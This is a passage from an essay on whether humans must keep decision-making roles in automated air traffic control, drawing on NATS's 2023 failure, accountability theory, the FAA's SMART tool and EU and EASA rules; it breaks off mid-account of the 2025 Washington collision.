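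Sullenberger improvised when he used the generator early and when he chose the river over the runways at LaGuardia and Teterboro, but the crew's teamwork came from training. Sullenberger flew, talked to the controller and looked for somewhere to land, while the first officer worked through the checklist. The first officer had only 37 hours on the A320, but he had just finished his course and found the right page at once. Sullenberger told investigators that training had "absolutely" helped, because it had taught him to keep control of the aircraft, manage the situation and land as soon as he could.

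Investigators used a simulator to test the decision to land on the river. Pilots who immediately turned back towards an airport landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. A real crew would have needed time to understand what had happened, so in one further attempt the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning and did not reach the runway. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river had given the people on board the best chance of survival.

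The river was therefore the best choice partly because people need time to think. A computer that immediately detected that the engines were beyond recovery, and calculated how far the aircraft could glide, might have been able to reach a runway. But the attempt would have been a large risk over a crowded city, since nearly half of the immediate turns failed. The aircraft had no such computer. The crew did not even have an indication from the engines that a restart was impossible, so the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying.

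Automation also helped with the landing. Sullenberger was flying more slowly than he intended, which the NTSB attributed partly to stress and workload. In the last 50 feet he pulled his control stick all the way back. The flight computers kept the aircraft from stalling, but they also limited how far he could raise the nose to soften the impact.

The NTSB praised the crew but attributed the outcome mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances". The water was calm, visibility was good, and boats were close by. The aircraft also happened to carry rafts that the flight did not require.

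Afterwards the NTSB recommended a checklist and simulator training for losing both engines at low altitude. The next crew should have a procedure for what Sullenberger had to work out for himself, and engineers could write a program for it too. Accidents gradually add to the situations people can plan for, although new aircraft and new software presumably create more that nobody has foreseen.

Both cases are famous because they ended well. The operators at Three Mile Island also faced a situation they did not recognise, and they made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. The successes show that people can handle unforeseen situations, but not how often they do.

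### The flight plan that stopped Britain's system

On 28 August 2023, software at NATS received a flight plan it could not process, and staff had to do its work by hand. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) examined the incident.

The software works out which part of each flight plan's route crosses British airspace and passes that part to controllers. The plan that stopped the software was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the code DVL. Eurocontrol's computer had added extra points to the route, as it normally does, and one of these was Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.

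The software tried to find where the flight would leave British airspace by looking for a point that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added, then accepted Deauville because its code, DVL, was in the original plan. In that plan, though, DVL referred to Devil's Lake, so the flight seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it.

The software was designed to disconnect itself when it produced an impossible result, so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. A backup system took over, but it ran the same software and received the same plan. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

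This case seems to support the argument that people are needed for situations nobody foresaw, because someone checking the route on a map would probably have seen at once that a flight to Paris does not leave British airspace in North Dakota.

Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the software typically processed 800 in a busy hour. Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure, because flow managers cut traffic to what staff could handle. They first limited British airspace to 360 flights an hour and eventually to 30. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the reviewers thought it had probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

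Controllers continued safely because the system stores processed flight data four hours ahead. They had usable information while managers arranged the restrictions, and staff concentrated on updating the plans of aircraft already in the air.

The reviewers asked whether NATS should keep a much larger manual fallback. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, working round the clock during the seven busiest months, could provide 80% of the software's capacity. They would cost £10.75 million a year, and NATS expected them to make more errors than the software. The reviewers agreed that a fallback on that scale was not justified on safety or cost grounds.

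The reviewers concluded that the system should have had a better way to handle the plan, such as setting it aside and processing the others. They were not persuaded by NATS's argument that the shutdown was justified because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty.

NATS had anticipated the problem. Its design document identified the need to handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the necessary logic when it wrote the software. The system processed more than 15 million flight plans before one exposed the mistake. Some problems that seem new are probably like this one, in that somebody anticipated them but the finished system could not handle them. Better testing would help in such cases, as would a backup that runs different software.

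People did solve the problem, but it took them hours, and a controller with two aircraft on converging paths has minutes at most. NATS's engineers kept reconnecting the system, but the same plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped it each time. They waited more than four hours before asking Frequentis Comsoft for help. Its engineers estimated that they then found the answer within half an hour.

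### How much time does a person have?

The National Research Council panel analysed human backup by comparing two times: how long controllers need to understand the traffic and regain control after automation fails, and how long the aircraft will stay apart without new instructions. The backup works only if controllers regain control before the aircraft get too close to each other.

The panel expected automation to reduce this margin, because denser traffic would give controllers less time to respond and lack of practice would make them slower. The panel noted that losing a radar is far worse during rush hour than in an empty sky at 3 a.m.

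The panel gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. A controller can handle 15 aircraft in a sector without help, and a program can handle 30. If the program stops with 15 aircraft in the sector, they will stay apart for about eight minutes. With 30 aircraft, about four times as many pairs could conflict, so the first loss of separation is assumed to come in a quarter of the time. The controller needs ten seconds per aircraft to work out where it is going and what it needs.

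| | 15 aircraft | 30 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that could conflict | 105 | 435 |
| Time before separation is lost | 8 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Time the controller needs | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Result | 5.5 minutes to spare | About 3 minutes too late |

At twice the normal load, two aircraft get too close before the controller has finished looking at the traffic. The controller then still has twice as many aircraft as one person can handle.

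On these assumptions, the controller can recover in time with 21 aircraft but not with 22. If a rule requires that a human be able to take over, managers can allow at most 21 aircraft into the sector. That is an increase of 40%, although the program could have doubled the traffic. Improving the program to handle 60 aircraft would not raise the limit. The real limit would be lower than 21, because a controller who regained control of 21 aircraft would have to get rid of six of them quickly.

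These figures are also averages. The National Research Council panel warned that planning for the typical response time can have very different implications from planning for the slowest. If a slow controller took three times the average, the margin with 15 aircraft would shrink from five and a half minutes to thirty seconds.

The cap applies only to the amount of traffic. With 15 aircraft in the sector, a program could still save fuel or prevent mistakes without weakening the fallback much, as long as controllers kept in practice. But people have often wanted full automation mainly to fit more aircraft into the sky, as in NASA's simulations of triple traffic, and a human fallback restricts that benefit most.

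Designers could give controllers more time, for instance by having a program issue only clearances that would keep every aircraft safe for fifteen minutes without further instructions, much as Mallard, the Bluebird agent, plans for a radio failure. These clearances would reserve more airspace for each aircraft, so fewer aircraft would fit. An independent backup program would not need the extra airspace, but then the immediate fallback would be a program rather than a person.

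### Can machines handle the unforeseen?

Programs that learn from examples can often handle cases that weren't among those examples. In July 2025, experimental AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has gone much further in mathematics since. But unlike a mathematical problem, an emergency in the air doesn't come with all the facts that matter, and it changes while the solver thinks.

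Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2025. They trained an AI weather model on data without the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5), then tested it on category 5 storms. The model predicted that storms would form but greatly underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model had some success forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

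By analogy, a traffic program might cope with a sudden runway closure at Munich because it had trained on closures at Madrid, but it might fail at a kind of event missing from all its training data. The weather model's mistakes are also worrying because a forecast of a moderate storm looks ordinary, so someone who relied on it would have had no obvious reason to step in.

In December 2025 a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless cars. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars blocked the streets while they waited, and Waymo had to suspend its service.

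Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights, but it seems not to have prepared for so many requests at once. The software handled most junctions, but the human fallback ran out of capacity, as it had at NATS. A stationary car is a nuisance and can delay a fire engine, but it is much safer than an airliner waiting for instructions.

There is less evidence from air traffic control. In the 2026 experiment with language models as controllers, longer instructions made the models perform worse, so writing more rules for emergencies may not help much. Mallard rehearses radio failures and unexpected winds, but only because its developers thought of them. Neither experiment tested whether a program could handle an emergency that its developers had not anticipated. To test this, examiners could write emergencies, keep them secret from the developers, and give the same ones to programs and human controllers.

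It is therefore too early to say that only people can handle unforeseen situations in air traffic, or to rely on a program to do so. A program might not have to solve every new problem if it could detect one and respond safely. Britain's flight-planning software detected an impossible route, and it could stop because controllers had hours of data in reserve. A program that separates aircraft cannot just stop, so it would have to alert someone early enough, and with few enough aircraft in the sector, for that person to take over.

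## Does accountability require that a human decide?

The case for keeping people as a safeguard against the unforeseen would weaken if machines learned to cope with it. The argument from accountability might survive even then. After a fatal collision, relatives and courts want someone to answer for it, and a program seems unable to do that however rarely it causes one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

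1. Someone must answer for each outcome.
2. Only humans can answer for anything.
3. Nobody can answer for what they had no authority over.
4. So a human must make each decision.

Charles Billings is a clear early source for the third premise. His principles of human-centred automation start from the pilot's responsibility for the flight, and in 1991 he noted that American regulations give the captain almost unlimited authority to fulfil it. He feared that under AERA, the FAA's plan for automated air traffic control, controllers' authority would no longer match their responsibility. MITRE expected controllers to rely on the computer to find conflicts, to treat every alert as valid and to use the automation as much as possible. Billings thought it "far from clear" that they would have more than limited authority, but "quite clear" that they would still be fully responsible for safety.

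Sidney Dekker, once Billings's research assistant, treats the mismatch between what controllers are responsible for and what they can detect as an ethical problem as well as a practical one. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, he recalls Billings asking how anyone could hold controllers responsible for conflicts that only a machine could reliably detect.

But managers can remove such a mismatch either by giving controllers more authority, as Billings wanted, or by holding them responsible for less. Billings made his own advice on traffic levels conditional on responsibility when he wrote that automation should not push traffic beyond what people could handle by hand "if humans are to remain fully responsible for system safety". The first two premises are meant to rule out the second remedy, because they imply that if the controller isn't responsible, nobody will be.

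### Must someone answer for every outcome?

To answer for an accident can mean explaining it, paying for it or accepting blame for it, and aviation already handles these separately. Investigators explain accidents, and under ICAO's rules they do so only to prevent more accidents, not to apportion blame. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers international flights, an airline must pay up to roughly $200,000 in compensation for a passenger's death even if it did nothing wrong. Neither the investigation nor the compensation depends on finding the person who made the fatal decision.

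Blame is different, because sometimes nobody deserves it. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023), an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, presents a hypothetical case in which a young woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A nurse follows the hospital's guidelines, which treat young women as low-risk, and puts her near the back of the queue. She has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were bad, whoever wrote them is responsible. But they may have been as good as anyone could make them, since even the best guidelines will fail some patients.

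The first premise is convincing if it means that someone must explain each accident, compensate the victims and find out whether anyone was at fault. It is much less convincing if it means that someone must always be at fault, because even human controllers can do everything right and still have an accident in their sector.

### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers have had more trouble with the second premise. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". A manufacturer or operator can normally be held responsible for what a machine does because they can know what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody could have predicted. Matthias thought it unfair to blame people for behaviour they had so little control over, and there is no point in blaming the machine.

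Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose unexpected targets. The commanding officer did not order the attack and could not have foreseen it. Nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft. Sparrow held that using force is unjust unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

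Sparrow's argument does not apply well to air traffic control. It is about autonomous weapons that kill people, and it relies on a principle about war. A program that separates aircraft is designed to prevent deaths, and its failures are accidents.

Matthias's argument applies better here, but not to every program. Hawk, one of Project Bluebird's agents, follows rules that its developers wrote, so they can usually find the rule behind a bad clearance. An agent that learned in a simulator is closer to the kind he had in mind. Its developers can stop it learning before it controls any traffic, so that the version in use is the one they tested, but they still may not be able to predict everything it will do.

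The usual reply to both philosophers is that the people who design, approve and operate a system can answer for it. Someone who puts an unpredictable program in charge of live traffic knowingly takes a risk, like the owner of a large, badly trained dog who lets it off the lead. Being unable to predict which child the dog would bite hardly excuses the owner. On this view, the provider's managers can answer for a clearance they didn't choose. They can answer for how they tested the program, what traffic they gave it and what they did about earlier warnings.

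Courts sometimes hold people responsible for accidents in systems they were not operating. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, which ran the Zurich control centre, of negligent homicide over the 2002 collision of two aircraft near Überlingen. Three managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth employee a fine. None of them had been directing the aircraft. The accident happened under human control, but the court could have held managers responsible in the same way if they had left a program on duty without a backup.

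The 737 MAX is a less encouraging precedent. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him the next year. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute a little to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it.

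That gap is real, but a rule that a human must decide would not have closed it. The MAX's pilots already had nominal command, and they died in the crashes. The gap came from how a large company divides its work, and it would exist even if the company's product had no software.

Alrawashdeh gives a reason why none of this is quite enough. Victims often need to confront whoever harmed them, and she thinks it makes no sense to resent a machine that cannot understand what a death means. Billings wanted automation to be "accountable" only in the sense that it should explain its actions on request or, where there is no time for that, that pilots should understand its rules beforehand. A program could meet that standard and still not give a grieving parent someone to confront. The second premise therefore seems right about blame, at least for present machines, but wrong about explanation. But a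 person can be to blame without having chosen the heading, as long as they were at fault.

### Authority without deciding every case

How much authority is enough? Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed an answer in 2018. They wanted to know what "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system would be, and they gave two conditions:

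- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on them.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Suppose a program controls a sector from midnight to five, when there are at most eight aircraft. It keeps them 5 miles apart and clears the way for any aircraft that declares an emergency, so it responds to the reasons people care about. The manager who approved it has studied the test results, knows that it performs badly in thunderstorms, and puts a controller on duty whenever they are forecast. The program plausibly meets both conditions, although no human decides where any aircraft goes.

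Now suppose a controller must approve every clearance from a program used for busier daytime traffic. The program handles thunderstorms badly, but nobody has told her, and her managers bought it without checking. A human is in the loop for every decision, but tracing fails because nobody responsible understands what the program can do.

The two conditions are not easy to apply. A manager may know how often a program fails without knowing why, and it is unclear whether that counts as understanding the program. "Relevant human reasons" is also vague, since the airline, the passengers and the villagers under the flight path want different things. But the account does show the error in the original argument. The third premise requires that whoever answers for an outcome had authority over it, and a person can have that authority without making every decision themselves.

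Alrawashdeh reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as a referee's, which apply rules that someone else made. She would keep computers away from original decisions but let them make derivative ones, provided that each can be traced to a person willing to take responsibility for it.

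In air traffic control, setting the separation minimum is an original decision, while most clearances are closer to the referee's decisions. She admits that the line between the two is blurry, but a controller improvising in an emergency would clearly be making an original decision. On her view, accountability requires humans to make the rules and perhaps to decide in some emergencies, but machines could do most of the job.

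Even the controllers' federation, IFATCA, treats responsibility as shared, rather than holding that one person must answer for each outcome. Guidance that an IFATCA working group presented in 2024 spreads responsibility across operators, supervisors, designers, decision makers and politicians. The group argues that since people build and use technology, every failure is a human failure, and the only question is how to divide the responsibility. It also accepts that people can delegate authority to technology. This seems reasonable, but it removes a reason for insisting that the controller make every decision.

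### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can keep a human in the loop without giving that person much authority. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can then become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

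One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as Herzberg walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own computer was driving, so stopping in time depended on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised the driver, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly and doing little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

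The driver had failed to do her job, so it would be wrong to call her a mere scapegoat. Elish's idea explains the lopsided result. The company had designed a job that people are known to do badly, for the reasons that the monitoring experiments suggest, and the driver received the only criminal penalty.

A nominal decider in air traffic control could easily end up in the same position. Suppose that a program proposes 120 clearances an hour, each needs a controller's approval, and a proper check takes 45 seconds. The controller can check at most 80 an hour and approves the other 40 on trust, because refusing them all would bring the sector to a halt. If one of those 40 leads to a collision, the recording will show that the controller approved it.

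This reverses Billings's principle that controllers must have authority because they are responsible. Here managers give a controller formal authority, which mainly serves to make the controller responsible. A rule that a human must approve everything can therefore weaken accountability, because the people who set the pace at 120 an hour can blame whoever pressed the button.

After an accident, the public tends to look first at the last person involved in a decision, and investigators reach the others much later. The BFU's report on the Überlingen collision covered staffing and maintenance at length, and the Swiss court punished managers. But two years after the collision, a man who had lost his wife and two children in it killed the controller.

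### Following a recommendation through SMART

The FAA's SMART tool is a useful test case because humans can intervene at several points and people are already arguing about who would answer for a mistake. SMART, part of a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence, began limited operations on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) and *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describe much the same path for a recommendation.

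| Stage | What happens | Who could stop it there |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and proposes changes to routes or times | Nobody |
| SMART centre in Washington | FAA specialists review the data and send recommendations on | The specialists |
| Command centre in Warrenton, Virginia | Staff pass recommendations to the facilities responsible for the airspace | Presumably the staff |
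| Local facility | Managers decide whether to act | The managers |
| Sector | A controller keeps the aircraft apart | The controller can redirect an aircraft, but inherits the plan |

The local managers formally make the decision, but the software strongly influences it by determining which of many possible changes anyone will consider. The specialists have the difficulty that Bainbridge described, because they can tell whether a proposed route looks sensible but not easily whether it is the best one. Two sets of people have let a proposal through before it reaches a local manager, who may reasonably assume that one of them checked it thoroughly, while each of them may be assuming the same about someone else.

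Accounts also differ about who makes the final decision. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica article, reports that local air traffic controllers decide whether to accept a recommendation, while Ryan and Pope say local managers do. This matters for accountability because a controller who could have refused a plan but didn't is in a different position from one whose manager had already accepted it.

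The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that makes recommendations about flow management and helps the agency and the airlines agree on routes and departure times before flights leave. Controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated". When the FAA writes that the tool identifies "potential conflicts", it seems to mean too many flights planned for the same airspace or runway, not two aircraft about to get too close.

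The border is less clear in some descriptions. The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026) reports that one of the company's two tools could predict when two flights might converge and suggest route changes to controllers. If it does that for aircraft already in the air, it is close to the level 4 conflict resolution that the American panel discussed. The FAA describes a more limited role for SMART.

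Flow management can still make separation harder. *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues, 1996), a report for NASA that Billings helped to write, gives an example from an earlier reform that let airlines choose more of their own routes. An airline began to file a more direct route from southern Florida to Minneapolis, which ran through the lanes that departures from Chicago O'Hare were using. The crossing traffic was too much for the controllers, who had to refuse the route or steer the flights around the area, which wasted time and fuel. The airline's planning decision was sensible for its own flights, but the controllers had to make it safe and had no part in making it.

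Something similar could happen with SMART. Suppose it recommends shorter routes for twelve flights, each harmless on its own, and all twelve reach one sector in the same 15 minutes as a thunderstorm. The controller falls behind, and two aircraft pass 3 miles apart. The inquiry will begin with the controller, who gave both aircraft their last clearance and is responsible for separation. The specialists, the command centre and the local managers all contributed, but each can truthfully say that controllers remained responsible for separation.

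More than two dozen members of Congress raised this problem on 9 October, in a letter asking the FAA to pause the rollout. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they asked how the agency would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to an incident, and how the tool would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and had heard that frontline staff learned of the rollout only days ahead or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The controllers' union later complained that the FAA had not consulted it on the tool's design, testing or introduction, according to *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

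If those complaints are accurate, they bear directly on tracing, because a manager or controller with no training on the tool can hardly understand its behavior well enough to answer for it.

Without pausing, the FAA extended SMART to centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, it announced an expansion to all 22 en route centres. Six days before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy*.

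The FAA had planned an initial 90-day evaluation, and the lawmakers had asked what standards the tool would have to meet before it went further. If the evaluation began at the launch, the agency expanded the system 40 days before the evaluation was due to end on 20 December. It does not appear to have published any results or standards by early December. In its announcement, the FAA credited SMART with helping to find better routes for 180 flights, which on average were 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures cover efficiency but not the testing and training the lawmakers had asked about.

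House Democrats have since asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into the matter. In late November they again asked for details of the safety testing, training and oversight, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

None of this shows that SMART is dangerous. Better planning may well make controllers' work easier, and flow managers have used computers for decades. SMART only makes recommendations, which humans can refuse, so it already satisfies nearly any rule that a human must decide. Yet the lawmakers still could not find out who would be accountable. To settle that, the FAA would have to say which office is accountable for which kind of error, and give that office the means to catch those errors.

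### What the rules actually reserve

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in systems the law classes as high-risk, but it reserves hardly any decisions for them. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The article generally requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only when a system remotely identifies someone by their face or other biometric data, and then two people must confirm it. For other high-risk systems, a human on the loop may be enough.

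Article 14 also applies to air traffic control only indirectly. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, but not in air traffic. Because aviation has its own safety law, most of the Act's articles don't apply to it, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. A grid operator may therefore have to deal with Article 14 itself, while an air traffic provider will have to deal with whatever version of it the aviation rules contain.

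The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to listed uses such as electricity supply, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on this question for aviation. It sorts AI systems by how much authority they leave to the person using them.

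| EASA level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Provides information, or helps the user choose | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Works with the user towards a shared goal, and can act on its own decisions under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the user can override it | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and the user cannot override it | None |

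EASA's scale includes decisions that no human can override, so the agency has not ruled them out in principle. But its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, published in November 2025 and open for comment until February 2026, cover only levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular fields of aviation. The restriction to the lower levels is a limited claim, like the American panel's in 1998, because EASA can extend the specifications to level 3 if the evidence justifies it.

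IFATCA goes further than either. Its policy that AI shall not replace the controller's decision would rule out all of level 3 and probably 2B. The 2024 guidance rejects scales of this type because presenting full automation as the final stage makes removing the human look like progress. That is a fair criticism of how people read the scales, though a scale can describe a level without recommending it.

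The guidance also maintains that automation is possible only where someone can fully control its inputs and surroundings, which is never the case in aviation. Taken literally, this is false, because a TCAS unit works even though nobody controls the weather or the other aircraft it encounters. The group's better argument, that someone has to manage surprises, is about performance rather than accountability.

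### Do oversight rules protect people or systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the most serious criticism of these rules in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that help judges or welfare officials. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, such as spot an algorithm's errors. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because human oversight looks like a safeguard even though it doesn't work. Officials can say that a human makes the final decision, and the frontline worker takes the blame when an algorithm goes wrong.

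The FAA's assurances about SMART show how this might happen in air traffic control without anyone intending it. The assurance that controllers still separate the aircraft is true and reassuring. But it does not answer whether the recommendations were tested in thunderstorms, and it may make that question seem less urgent.

Green proposed that institutions should oversee the use of algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that any human oversight it relied on would work. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review its case. Under this proposal, SMART's 90-day evaluation would have come before its national rollout.

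His criticism is strongest against rules that simply require a human to be present. It is weaker against a rule like Article 14, which places the main duty on the maker, who has to build a system that people can oversee effectively. Under another article, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that gave a controller 120 clearances an hour to check would find it harder to blame the controller, because the design would itself be a breach. We don't yet know whether regulators and courts will read "effectively" that strictly, since the duty hasn't started to apply.

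Relying on institutions alone is also unwise, because the agency that justifies a system often wants to save money with it. That same pressure made Moor's case-by-case test risky. A person in the control room sees the traffic every day and may notice a problem months before reviewers do. If that person has the legal power to stop the system, and managers cannot punish them for using it, they are a check that doesn't depend on the agency's honesty. They would be useful even if they couldn't catch individual mistakes within seconds, because they could notice after a few weeks that the program keeps sending aircraft into the same trouble spot in the sector, and switch it off until someone explains why.

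## What evidence should count in claims about human roles?

Green wanted agencies to show that human oversight works before they relied on it. People who say humans must make certain decisions are rarely asked for similar evidence, even when their real claim is that humans make those decisions better. Evidence can test such a claim only if the claim is specific enough for some result to count against it.

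### What one counterexample can do

One sound counterexample refutes the claim that humans must make every decision of some kind. Anyone who says that only people can safely choose a manoeuvre on which lives depend has to account for TCAS, which chooses manoeuvres to avoid mid-air collisions. But one counterexample doesn't show that most decisions can be made without a human. If controlling a sector involves forty kinds of decision (an invented number), a machine that makes one of them well doesn't show that machines can make the other thirty-nine.

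A counterexample has to match the claim it is used against. The software that separates delivery drones near Dallas is a counterexample to the claim that all aircraft need human controllers to keep them apart, but not to the claim that airliners do. If a controller checks every suggestion a program makes, the program isn't a counterexample to either claim, because the controller may be what keeps the aircraft safe.

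Someone who meets a counterexample can reasonably narrow the claim, for instance to decisions that allow more than a minute for thought. Replying that TCAS only reacts and doesn't decide is less reasonable, unless the person also explains what a machine would have to do to count as deciding. Without that explanation, no evidence could count against the claim.

Sweeping claims in favour of machines have the same weakness. The 737 MAX crashes refute the claim that automatic safety functions always make flying safer, but do not establish how often such functions do.

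### Turning a slogan into a test

"Controllers must resolve conflicts" is too vague to test. Someone who believes it because they think controllers are safer could make it testable by answering a few questions.

| Question | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which decision? | Choosing a new heading or level for two airliners that would otherwise lose separation within ten minutes |
| In which conditions? | Upper airspace, at most 12 aircraft in the sector, working radar, no thunderstorms |
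| As of when? | Programs available in December 2026 |
| Compared with what? | A controller with today's alerts, against a program working alone |
| By what measure? | Losses of separation per 100,000 flight hours, with closer passes counting for more |

The claim is then that the controller will lose separation less often than the program in those conditions. A trial could support or contradict this claim, and a negative result would not count against claims about thunderstorms or busier sectors.

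The date of the evidence matters because programs change quickly. Hawk, one of the Bluebird agents, changed between its two attempts at the exam. A claim about what machines do badly therefore needs a review date.

People probably neglect the choice of comparison more than any other part of the evidence. A program working alone is rarely the only alternative to a controller. Others might include a controller with a better alert, two controllers instead of one, or fewer aircraft in the sector. A program can perform better than today's arrangement and still be worse than a cheaper improvement that nobody tested.

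### Records and reasons

Once a claim names a decision, somebody has to judge how well people and machines make that decision. Moor divides evidence of competence into the record of past decisions and the reasons the decision maker gives for them.

A track record is most useful as evidence of competence when the standard for success is clear. A horse either wins or loses, so a bettor who keeps picking winners is competent even if he can't explain how. Reasons matter more when the standard is unclear. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and judge the answer.

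Air traffic control includes decisions of both kinds, and many that fall in between.

| Decision | Standard | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether two aircraft will pass within 5 miles | Clear | Record |
| Noticing that a pilot has read back the wrong level | Clear | Record |
| Choosing a clearance to resolve a conflict | Clear for separation, less so for efficiency | Record, then reasons |
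| Choosing the landing order | Clear for delay, fuzzy for fairness | Both |
| Deciding when a controller needs a second pair of eyes | Mostly fuzzy | Mainly reasons |
| Choosing which of two aircraft in distress lands first | Fuzzy | Reasons |

Moor adds that reasons can matter even under a clear standard, if the record is missing or untrustworthy. This applies to preventing collisions, the most important part of a controller's work. Everyone agrees that a collision is a failure, but collisions are so rare that hardly any controller or program has a record that distinguishes skill from luck. For this reason, the examiners who failed Hawk on safety judged its methods.

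Engineers can also look inside a program, which helps when it cannot explain its decisions. Moor thought this useful but not essential, since people judge one another's competence without looking inside anyone's head. He warned that a well-designed program may perform badly and that one with a good record may have hidden bugs.

He recommended asking, whenever a computer makes decisions, exactly what it is competent to do and how anyone has demonstrated that competence. A company might announce that a computer has decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer only listed the fifth with the least seniority. An air traffic provider might announce that a program "controls" the night traffic, when the routes it handles never cross.

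### What one accident proves

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet arriving from Wichita collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives the investigators' analysis of the decisions that people and machines made in the last few minutes before the collision. Homendy presented it to a congressional committee as head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

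One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, up to 12 aircraft at a time. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter's crew about the jet, which was circling to land on a different runway from the aircraft behind it. The crew did not receive the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. Their instructor pilot said they had the traffic in sight and asked to stay clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

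Later a conflict alert sounded in the tower. About six seconds after it began, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked most of the instruction. TCAS in the jet had announced "traffic, traffic" some 20 seconds before the aircraft collided at 278 feet. It could not issue a resolution advisory because its designers had suppressed those advisories below 900 feet during descent to avoid needless alarms.

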